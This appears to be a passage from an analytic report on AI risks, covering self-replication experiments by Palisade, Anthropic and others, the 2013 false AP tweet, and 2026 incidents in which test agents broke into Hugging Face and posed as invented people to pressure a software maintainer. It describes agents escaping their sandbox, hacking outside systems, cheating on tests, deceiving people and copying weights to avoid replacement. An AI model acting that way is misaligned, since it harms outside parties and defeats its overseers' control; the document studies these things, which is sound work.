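Epidemiologists do the same calculation for diseases, and some of their other results apply here. If defenders find copies at random and each copy makes an average of two more, an outbreak that starts with a single copy still has about an even chance of dying out, because somebody may remove the first copy early. With ten copies at the start, the chance falls below one in a thousand. Growth also slows as targets run out. Once half of the suitable machines are protected or already taken, half of the attempts that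 would have succeeded fail, and each copy makes an average of one new copy instead of two. Defenders can therefore stop the spread without protecting every machine.

The calculation treats each removal as independent of the others, which is probably too pessimistic. When investigators find one copy, they can learn what to look for and remove others faster. But defenders have to remove nearly all the copies, and Euronews (2026) reports the researchers' warning that shutting down one infected computer isn't enough if working copies already exist elsewhere.

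### From separate skills to whole copies

Researchers began testing for self-replication while AI models still failed at it. In 2023 the group now called METR built four simple agents from the language models GPT-4 and Claude and gave them twelve tasks that a self-copying system would need to do. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. The researchers told the agents what to do in each task, and the companies that developed the models kept the real weights.

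In December 2024 Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that AI had crossed a "red line". They had told agents running on two open models to replicate. Llama 3.1-70B succeeded in half of the trials and Qwen2.5-72B in 90 per cent, and the agents made real copies of their own weights. But the researchers ran few trials and had given the agents the access they needed, so the agents didn't have to break into anything. The job took about thirty steps of ordinary computer work, and a person who could install a program could have done much the same. In a larger study the following March, 11 of 32 systems succeeded, the smallest of them with 14 billion weights.

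RepliBench, from April 2025, divides self-replication into four groups of skills: obtaining resources, getting a model's weights out, setting them up on another computer, and staying there. It reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of at least one success in ten tries on 15 of the 20 kinds of task. A model that succeeds only 7 per cent of the time would meet that standard, since its chance of at least one success in ten tries is 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52 per cent.

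The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has followed the trend the longest. The success rate in its tests rose from about 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. This is strong evidence of progress, but the tests measure separate skills, not the chance of a complete copy. A model that succeeds at each step of a four-step job 60 per cent of the time would complete the whole job only 13 per cent of the time.

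The two main experiments of 2026 combined the steps. In both, the model whose weights were copied and the obstacles to copying differed from what the headlines described.

| Test | Told to replicate? | Whose weights were copied | Defences | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan, December 2024 | yes | the agent's own | access provided | 50% and 90% |
| RepliBench, April 2025 | told to do separate tasks | no complete run | simplified tasks | better than even within ten tries on 15 of 20 kinds of task |
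| AISI, 2023 to 2025 | told to do separate tasks | no complete run | simplified tasks | from 5% to 60% |
| Palisade, May 2026, open models | yes | the agent's own | one planted weakness, no monitoring | 0% to 33% |
| Palisade, May 2026, closed models | yes | another model's | the same | 0% to 81% |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | yes | another, smaller model's | no login needed | all eight machines in four of five trials |

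### Palisade's chain of four machines

In earlier studies, the agent was given access to a second computer. Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, California, required their agents to break in. The team set up a server with one easily exploited security hole, told the agent to get in and install a copy there, and counted the attempt as a success only if the copy answered questions. The closed models, Claude and GPT, have no access to their own weights, so the team had them install a copy of the open model Qwen3.5-122B.

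Many runs ended because the model refused to take part. Air and colleagues exclude those runs from their success rates, and the table gives the results with and without them.

| Model | Weights copied | Success, refusals left out | Success, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | its own | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | its own | 0 of 25 | 0 of 26 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | its own | 4 of 31 (13%) | 4 of 31 (13%) |
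| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen's | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen's | 6 of 37 (16%) | 6 of 43 (14%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen's | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen's | 0 of 47 | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen's | 0 of 85 | 0 of 127 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen's | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |

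Leaving out refusals is reasonable if the worry is a criminal with an open model, who can reword the request or train the refusals away. The last column, which counts refusals, is fairer for a model that people use as the company supplies it, because refusing is part of how that model behaves.

The 81 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 is the figure most likely to make headlines, but it isn't self-replication, because the agent installed a Qwen model rather than a copy of itself. The result shows that Opus can do the work, but the Qwen model it leaves behind succeeds far less often. Air and colleagues present the result as an estimate of what open models may manage once they catch up.

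They also write that the small Qwen3.6-27B "already matches" GPT-5.4, because both succeeded a third of the time. The comparison is uneven because GPT-5.4 had to install a much larger model and the two agents used different supporting software. Progress among small models is also less certain than it looks. Qwen3.6-35B succeeded four times and its same-sized predecessor never did, but if the two were equally good, all four successes would still have gone to the newer one by chance about one time in twelve. The improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 is far too large to be due to chance.

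In the tests, breaking into a server was mostly easier than getting the copy to work. Claude Opus 4.5 gained full control of the server in every run in which it didn't refuse, but then usually failed to get the copy working. Outside the tests, breaking in would probably be the harder part. Air and colleagues expect the main bottleneck to be finding servers that are reachable, badly protected and powerful enough.

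The researchers' best evidence that an AI could spread is a chain experiment, in which copies made further copies. In one version, they saved each successful copy and used it as the attacker in a new set of runs. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19 per cent of runs at the first step, 9 per cent at the second and 6 per cent at the third. At those rates, with one try per step, about one chain in a thousand would complete all three steps. A real copy could try again, however, and the saved copies were capable of producing others.

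In the other version, the team rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India and gave one instruction to Qwen3.6-27B on the first. The model broke into the second machine, installed itself there, passed on the instruction and started the copy, which did the same to the third, and so on until the fourth. The chain took two hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened. This meets a strict definition of self-replication because each copy made the next. However, the team had prepared the machines, and each copy's next target was at a known address. Air and colleagues report only one such run, which shows that a chain is possible but doesn't provide a success rate.

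These results suggest that spread depends mainly on how many attempts each copy makes. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to notice an intruder. If one in three attempts succeeds and a copy survives ten days, it needs to find only one suitable target about every three days for the outbreak to grow. If it finds one a month, each copy leaves about 0.1 new ones and the outbreak dies out quickly. No experiment has shown which rate is closer to the truth. The ten-day median also covers intruders of all sorts, few of whom move files this large.

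### Anthropic's television boxes

Palisade's copies need expensive processors that few computers have. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Zhou and Freeman (2026) asked whether small models could spread among cheap household devices instead.

The researchers tested the parts separately. In one experiment, Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion weights, had to get a language model running on unfamiliar hardware, and it succeeded on eight of nine types. In another, they divided Gemma4-26B among 15 off-brand Android television boxes that cost about $55 each, because the model was too big for any one box. It ran at 0.39 tokens a second. A token is a word or part of one, so a paragraph of 100 words would take more than five minutes.

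The third experiment tested whether an agent could spread between machines. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* describes eight rented cloud computers that imitated Android devices and required no password or login. The researchers placed an agent on one and told it to find the others, move to them and set up a working model on each. Of the open models, only GLM-5.2 succeeded, reaching all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other.

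GLM-5.2 has 744 billion weights, which take up more than a terabyte, so it couldn't have run on those machines. Instead, it ran on a separate server and installed Llama 3.1 8B, a far smaller model from another developer. The small copies couldn't have carried on without GLM-5.2, so switching off that one server would have stopped the entire spread, even though the study's headline suggests nobody could stop it.

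Zhou and Freeman acknowledge most of this. They write that models of up to 30 billion weights can do many of the steps but make mistakes when combining them. Small models have been improving steadily, and Zhou and Freeman forecast that one will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they continue at the same rate. The forecast relies on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many general tests, so it assumes that a small model with the same overall score would be equally good at this task. Even if that is true, the small model would only have matched GLM-5.2's performance on a simplified network without passwords.

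When small models left notes for later copies, their success rate at setting up a model rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent in later ones, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*. This finding may matter more than the forecast, because it shows that identical copies can get better at their work by using notes from earlier ones. Estimates of how fast such models spread therefore can't necessarily treat the success rate as constant, since it could nearly double without any change to the weights.

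### Planted weaknesses, huge files and watchful networks

On X, Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the free operating system Rocky Linux, dismissed Anthropic's study. He noted that the researchers' own software launched the programs, that the programs had instructions to spread, and that the researchers had deliberately left access open. The experiment "was engineered to succeed", he wrote, and still failed to demonstrate its headline. Both sides have a commercial interest, since Anthropic sells closed models that compete with free ones and Kurtzer's company depends on open-source software. But his facts are right, and his strongest point is that the study failed to demonstrate its headline, because no small model spread by itself.

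Palisade's experiment is open to a similar complaint. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and said the results might look far less frightening in a company with even a medium level of monitoring, according to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*. Air and colleagues themselves list most of the protections their test environment lacked. They add that real websites rarely store the underlying computer's passwords where the test targets did.

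These objections imply a lower success rate, but not zero, because weak systems exist and the holes Palisade planted are common types. Other researchers have tried less tidy networks. The research group cleverhans describes a worm that runs an open model on captured machines and lets weaker captured devices consult the powerful ones, so it needs no server of its own. Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, reports an overall success rate of about 37 per cent for a full attack in a worm experiment. Clark calls that concerning but also poor. A worm that can keep trying can fail many times and still spread, so a low success rate in a test is only limited reassurance.

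The size of a model's files is another obstacle to self-replication. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, experts said that moving hundreds of gigabytes through a company's network would create a lot of suspicious traffic. One of them, Watkins, said that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos couldn't feasibly replicate at present. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B take up 119 gigabytes and would take more than two and a half hours to copy over a connection of 100 megabits a second. GLM-5.2 would take most of a day.

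Smaller models weaken this objection. A model with 9 billion weights, stored at half a byte each, fits into 4.5 gigabytes and takes six minutes to transfer over the same connection, no longer than a film would. A copy can also download an open model from a public website, as some of Palisade's agents did without any suggestion from the researchers. But the models that are easy to move still fail at the whole job. The objections about size and ability can each be answered, but so far nobody has answered both with the same model.

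Small models on cheap devices are also slow. Tom's Hardware reports Anthropic's estimate that, at the speed of a television box, Qwen3.5-9B would need 28 to 51 hours to set itself up and Gemma4-26B 71 to 150 hours. If a copy always finds a vulnerable device, needs 28 hours for each attempt and succeeds 45 per cent of the time, it has to survive for at least 2.6 days on average to replace itself. At 150 hours an attempt, it would have to survive for two weeks.

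A television box might well allow that, because hardly anyone inspects one. At its peak, the Kimwolf botnet was a network of more than two million hijacked devices. Tom's Hardware calculates that a model would need about 6,300 years of work to set up that many, even at the fastest speed, and calls the result unintimidating. But that total doesn't show how long the spread would take if the copies shared the work. One copy becomes two million after 21 doublings, and at three days each, in line with Zhou and Freeman's estimate of "days", this would take nine weeks if nothing slowed it down. The magazine's stronger objection is that, by Anthropic's own estimate, all those devices together would have the computing power of about 40 data-centre processors, so a criminal who wanted computing power could get it with far less trouble.

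As for monitoring, Air and colleagues reply that their agents moved and installed the weights in many ways, so defenders would have no single pattern to look for, and that large transfers are normal wherever people work with AI. Each replication also took only 30 to 60 minutes. This argument is convincing for a laboratory full of AI servers but much less so for a dentist's office, where any program that fills the graphics card and sends out 119 gigabytes would be unusual. TechRadar reports that Anthropic also sees an advantage for defenders here. A worm that waits to avoid attention spreads more slowly because it makes fewer attempts a day.

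### Able, but inclined?

All of these experiments tested whether a model can copy itself when told to. The Decoder makes this point about Palisade's study, and so do Air and colleagues, who use "propensity" for the separate question of whether a model would copy itself without being told. A model's success in these tests is not evidence that it would.

For a worm that a criminal releases, ability is all that matters, since the criminal supplies the intention. Inclination matters for the film version, in which the system decides to spread. Here the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers arranged a reason for it to do so:

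- Alexander Meinke and colleagues found in 2024 that leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that they would be replaced.
- Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. Given an opportunity, it tried to take its weights elsewhere in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, against 0.5 per cent without that training.
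- Boxuan Zhang and colleagues reported in 2025 that more than half of the models they tested tried to replicate when they were under pressure to keep a service running.

In the third case, the models controlled software designed to start and stop copies of programs. Adding copies is often the right response to a busy service, so the models may have made some of them because they were overzealous about the task, not because they wanted to survive. The first two cases are harder to explain this way. They show that a model can copy itself as a means to another goal, as Steve Omohundro predicted. But researchers staged the opportunities, and the gap between 0.5 and 35 per cent shows how much the behaviour depended on their preparation.

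AISI saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, though the models' measured ability to self-replicate grew twelvefold over the same period. This is reassuring about those models in those tests, but less so about future ones, because companies are training agents to pursue longer tasks, and an agent can't finish a task if someone switches it off halfway. Air and colleagues think an inclination to self-replicate could plausibly develop this way, but they present no evidence that it has.

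A model inclined to copy itself would also face a harder task than a criminal would. The most capable models belong to companies, and some may have more than 5 trillion weights, according to the estimate in Nolan's article. Such a model would have to get its weights past its developer's security and then find a data centre that would run them. Models small enough to run on stolen hardware currently make mistakes when they try to copy themselves.

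The companies have become less strict about self-replication as their models have got better at it. Anthropic's safety policy at first treated autonomous replication as a reason for stricter safeguards. The 2024 version reduced it to a checkpoint, and the February 2026 version dropped it from the relevant list of thresholds. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer holds up a release. The Morris worm did harm just by copying itself, which is a counterexample to one possible defence of these changes, that copying is harmless until the copies do something else. A company that waits for a second dangerous ability before adding safeguards may need them for self-replication alone.

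### Has it happened yet?

Ordinary computer worms have spread in the wild for decades, but by mid-October 2026 there was no publicly confirmed case of a language model spreading by copying its own weights from one stranger's computer to the next. Zhou and Freeman, who had good reason to mention any such case, write only that such models may soon be possible. AI agents broke into outside systems in several incidents that year, but an agent can do that while its weights stay in its developer's data centre.

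Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, told *The Guardian* that the world is fast approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers. His team's results support only part of this claim. In their tests, a model spread across three machines that the team had prepared. Whether it could spread to thousands depends on how often a copy would find a suitable target and how long it would last, and nobody has measured either.

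A few hidden copies could exist without anyone knowing, though a fast-growing population would be hard to miss. If investigators find a copy, they should be able to work out what it is more easily than they can with a drone strike, because the seized computer may still contain the model's weights, its instructions and a record of which machine it was copied from.

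## Cases that fit several categories, and harms that fit none

Some real events don't fit neatly into one of the four fears, though the fears are easy to tell apart as stories. For example, in April 2013 a false tweet moved the American stock market, and in July 2026 AI agents acted against outsiders during two separate tests.

### The false tweet of 2013

At 1:07 p.m. New York time on 23 April 2013, hackers who had taken over the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), a news agency, falsely reported two explosions in the White House and an injury to President Obama. The Syrian Electronic Army, a group that supported Syria's President Assad, claimed responsibility. MPR News' *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (2013) mentions earlier phishing attempts on the agency, messages meant to trick staff into giving away their passwords.

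Prices fell for about three minutes. The Dow Jones index dropped from 14,697 to 14,554, roughly 1 per cent. Business Insurance's *Hackers seize AP Twitter feed, send market moving bogus message* puts the temporary loss in the S&P 500 at $136.5 billion. The oil price also dipped, according to the Associated Press (2013), which published its correction at 1:12. ABC News' *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013) reports that Twitter suspended the account after 15 minutes and about 4,000 retweets. By 1:45 the Dow was firmly above the previous day's close (Memmott, 2013).

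The $136.5 billion is the fall in price multiplied by all the shares in the index, most of which nobody sold. An investor who didn't trade between one and two lost nothing. Someone who sold at the bottom lost about 1 per cent, and the buyer gained it.

The tweet certainly deceived people and probably deceived programs as well. The Week's *The AP Twitter hack* blames software that reads headlines and trades on them, and Daily Maverick reports that some traders attributed both the fall and the recovery to automatic trading. This evidence is weak because people can also sell a lot in three minutes. An investigator would need order logs like those from the 2010 crash to find out how much of the selling came from programs that had read the tweet.

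Such a program can be simple. For example, it might give a headline three points for "explosions", three for "White House" and two for "injured", double the total if the source is a major news agency, and sell at ten points or more. The tweet scores sixteen, so the program sells. The same rule would have made its owner money if the news had been true. The owner could make the program wait for a second source, but a competitor whose program doesn't wait would sell first at a better price.

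Of the four fears, automated trading comes closest to fitting this case. But a hacker started the fall, and it might not have triggered a safeguard against crashes. The rule that regulators tried out after 2010 paused trading in a share when its price moved 10 per cent in five minutes, and the Dow fell only 1 per cent here.

### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and data. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's servers during a test of the agents' hacking skills. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent receives a program with a known weakness and must use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access.

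According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Agents stuck on such tasks found a way to leave each other messages in a system they used to install software, and then a way to reach the internet through it. They got into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, using login details left exposed online and weaknesses they discovered themselves. They ran commands on dozens of servers and obtained some private data.

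Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, a safety group, investigated separately. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. These counts are approximate because the researchers had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from the report, though the researchers say they marked any omission that mattered to their conclusions.

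Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked. Early accounts, including Fortune (2026), had said the agents were searching for the answers. Within hours the agents had worked out how to reconstruct the flags, but they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

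The agents chose and attacked a target without a person's approval, which seems to fit the definition of an autonomous weapon, but nobody had built or sent them as one. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". An army could deliberately use agents with the same skills for a cyberattack, and that case would look quite different.

The OpenAI incident isn't a confirmed case of self-replication either. OpenAI's account describes stolen credentials and commands run on other companies' servers, but no agent copying its weights there. OpenAI itself had launched the tens of thousands of agents for an ordinary experiment, whereas the popular story assumes that so many agents must come from an AI that copies itself.

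### False colleagues for a software maintainer

Between 25 and 28 July, during a different hacking test run by the UK's AISI, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source program. Anyone can read such a program's code and propose changes, which a maintainer accepts or rejects. The agent researched the project's maintainers and posed as several invented people to press one maintainer to approve its code. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless.

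AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The runs weren't independent, though, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

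AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. Some instructions also misled the agent into thinking that no permitted solution existed, although it behaved this way in some runs with correct instructions too. AISI can't yet say when the agent was treating the maintainer as a real person and when as part of a fictional exercise. The account comes from AISI, which ran the test and declined to be interviewed by Scientific American, but it plans to have METR review the incident.

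The manipulation did not rely on affection, since the maintainer had no relationship with the agent and hadn't chosen to talk to an AI. The false identities could work only by making it look as though several people agreed. A careful review of the code helped him, but the reminders that companion chatbot laws require would not have.

### Seven cases and two ways of sorting them

The table adds four harms that the popular list leaves out. A hiring tool that learns from a firm's past decisions can repeat the prejudice in them. Someone can use a deepfake, a recording or image forged with AI, to deceive people, for example by imitating a director's voice on a call to request a payment. A program may put people out of work because it works well. A language model might help someone make a biological weapon by explaining a step they couldn't work out alone.

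The third column uses the definitions in MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*.

| Case | Which of the four fears fits | MIT domain and subdomain | What the labels hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| False AP tweet | trading, partly | AI system safety: lack of robustness, if the trading programs count as AI | the hackers needed a stolen login, not AI |
| Hugging Face | none, though it resembles weapons and self-copying | AI system safety: AI pursuing its own goals; multi-agent risks | some of the tasks were impossible |
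| Software maintainer | assistants, but only the steering | AI system safety: AI pursuing its own goals | the testers had switched off filters and allowed internet access |
| Biased hiring tool | none | discrimination: unfair discrimination | many employers may use the same tool |
| Deepfake fraud | none, unless the fraudster courts the victim | misuse: fraud and scams | a firm let one phone call authorise a payment |
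| Job loss | none | socioeconomic: inequality and worse jobs | who keeps the money saved |
| Help with a biological weapon | none; a person chooses the target | misuse: weapons development; or dangerous capabilities | the same answers can help a vaccine researcher |

The table can't show how often real harms fall outside the popular list, because these cases were chosen to test the list's limits. It does show that the MIT classification covers nearly all of them, including the harms that the four fears omit. The tweet fits awkwardly because the misuse headings require somebody to use an AI system, and the hackers apparently didn't.

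The evidence for the four added harms is uneven. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that fraud and blackmail with AI-generated content are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited. They also report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests couldn't rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. That is a good reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that anyone has received such help. According to Inside Privacy, they concluded in February that agents so far complement workers rather than replace them.

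### The use of a short list

A list of four stories is easy to remember, and a voter who has seen a film about each can follow a debate on the subject. Hardly anyone will memorise MIT's 24 subdomains, and the database behind them has grown to 1,725 entries. Slattery and colleagues argue that inconsistent terms hinder a coordinated response. A few familiar names would avoid some of that confusion if people agreed on what the names cover.

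The stories can also help identify who should be responsible for each danger, such as market regulators for trading, the talks in Geneva for weapons and state legislators for companion chatbots. A single ministry for "AI risk" would have to build expertise in all these fields from scratch. Nobody is obviously responsible for self-replication yet. AISI measures it but is not a regulator, and the leading companies have loosened their own rules on it.

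Ownership works less well when someone else controls the easiest remedy. After the false tweet, the SEC, America's market regulator, looked into the price swing. But according to Business Insurance, security experts had been asking Twitter for years to introduce two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity in addition to a password. That might have kept the hackers out, but the SEC doesn't set login rules for social networks.

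No institution was prepared to take charge of the Hugging Face case. The company reported the intrusion to the police before it knew whose agents were responsible. When OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed there had been "no malicious intent". The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* predicted that the incident would raise questions about liability and disclosure. A short list is a reasonable introduction for the public, but a government that divided its work by the same list would have had no office to handle either of the July incidents.

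### Causes that the stories share

Separating the dangers into four stories also makes it harder to see what they have in common, most clearly speed. AP corrected the false tweet within five minutes, which is quick for a newsroom, but prices had already stopped falling. An exchange can pause trading, as one did for five seconds in 2010. The maintainer's review created a similar delay in the software case, because the agent could write code and invent colleagues quickly but still had to wait for a person's decision.

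A lack of monitoring sometimes causes harm that people blame on speed. OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face on 11 July, and OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July. The company estimates that if its system for monitoring agents' written reasoning had been running on this test, it would have raised an alert more than a day before the break-in. One of its teams had noticed unauthorised messages and internet access as early as May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

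Another shared cause is the use of many copies of one model. In an invented example, a good applicant applies to ten firms, each with a hiring tool that wrongly rejects one good applicant in five. If the tools' mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If all ten firms use the same tool and it judges her application the same way each time, the chance is one in five. The firms make no more mistakes on average, but their mistakes now fall on the same people. The same problem could arise when financial firms rely on a few models, or when loitering munitions share software that mistakes one kind of farm vehicle for a tank.

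Copies don't always act alike, however. Some of the agents that found the message board declined to join the attack, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. The agents' shared situation may have mattered as much as their shared weights, since 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed were among the 198 that no model had solved.

Those tasks also show what a poorly specified goal can do. If training gives an agent a reward of 1 for a passing answer and 0 for anything else, honest work on an impossible task always earns 0. Cheating earns 1 whenever it succeeds, so training strengthens it. If the agent could earn 0.2 by stopping, cheating would earn more on average only if it worked more than one time in five. But an agent with a one-in-ten chance of solving a hard but solvable task would also earn more on average by giving up.

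OpenAI plans to reward agents for *correctly* recognising broken tasks, which would remove the incentive to give up on genuine ones. This requires knowing which training tasks are broken, and ExploitGym's developers hadn't realised that some of their own tasks were. OpenAI also found that similar cheating had increased during the model's training and earned rewards, and thinks this may have contributed to the attack.

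Some of the popular fears involve systems with poorly chosen goals. Waddell & Reed's program had a target for trading volume but none for price, and chatbots learn to flatter when companies train them on users' approval. Poorly chosen goals don't explain every harm, since a weapon deliberately used against civilians, or a model that helps a poisoner, may be doing exactly what its user asked.

Responsibility can become unclear in several ways. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI acknowledged its part five days later. Authority was even less clear among the agents. One paused after noting that it shouldn't do unauthorised harm to real systems, but carried on when another agent posted "GO", which it treated as permission.

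The Red Cross committee's answer about commanders, that whoever activates a system is responsible for what it does, works fairly well for the companies here. OpenAI and AISI had both launched the agents, accepted that their own arrangements had contributed, and had the records to trace what happened. A criminal running an open model on stolen computers wouldn't publish a report and would leave investigators with less evidence.

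### Three groups in the International AI Safety Report

Governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* after a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed to the February 2026 edition. Bengio and colleagues sort risks into three groups, with eight headings in total.

| Group | Meaning | Headings |
|---|---|---|
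| Malicious use | somebody uses AI to cause harm on purpose | AI-generated content and crime; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical risks |
| Malfunctions | a system fails or acts outside its intended limits | reliability; loss of control |
| Systemic risks | harm to society from widespread use | labour markets; human autonomy |

The three groups come much closer than the four fears to following a single principle, because each corresponds to a way harm arises. They also cover deepfake fraud, job loss and biological weapons. Self-replication would belong under loss of control, and dependence on a chatbot would fit best under human autonomy.

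The problem is in the subheadings, which are mostly kinds of harm, each listed under only one cause. "Cyberattacks" and "influence and manipulation" are both listed under malicious use. Yet in July 2026 OpenAI's agents carried out a cyberattack that no person intended, and an agent in AISI's test manipulated a maintainer without anyone telling it to. Both incidents could go under loss of control, but then a reader who wanted to know how cyberattacks happen would have to look in two places. The MIT researchers avoid this by recording the cause and the kind of harm separately.

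"Malfunctions" has a further weakness. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the report's first edition, objects that reliability is related to safety but isn't the same thing. The program that sold futures in the 2010 crash was reliable, and an inspector looking for malfunctions or malice would have passed it. A crash caused by such programs would have to count as a systemic risk, but the two headings in that group are about jobs and autonomy.

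The first edition's systemic risks included "market concentration and single points of failure", which covers the danger of relying on a few models. The 2026 edition has no separate heading for this. Bengio and colleagues also dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI's abilities, leaving broader concerns to other bodies such as a new United Nations scientific panel. This division of labour is sensible, but a reader who took the eight headings for a complete list might wrongly conclude that the biased hiring tool was no longer a problem.

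Autonomous weapons are also missing, although they are the one fear that appeared in every earlier list compared here. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) covers only general-purpose AI and gives these weapons as an example of the narrow, single-task AI it excludes. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a survey from November, calls military uses an important part of the subject but also excludes them. Weapons have their own forum in Geneva, but the definitions there wouldn't cover a general-purpose language model that only suggests targets, and they don't cover Lavender either. The eight headings don't cover military uses at all.
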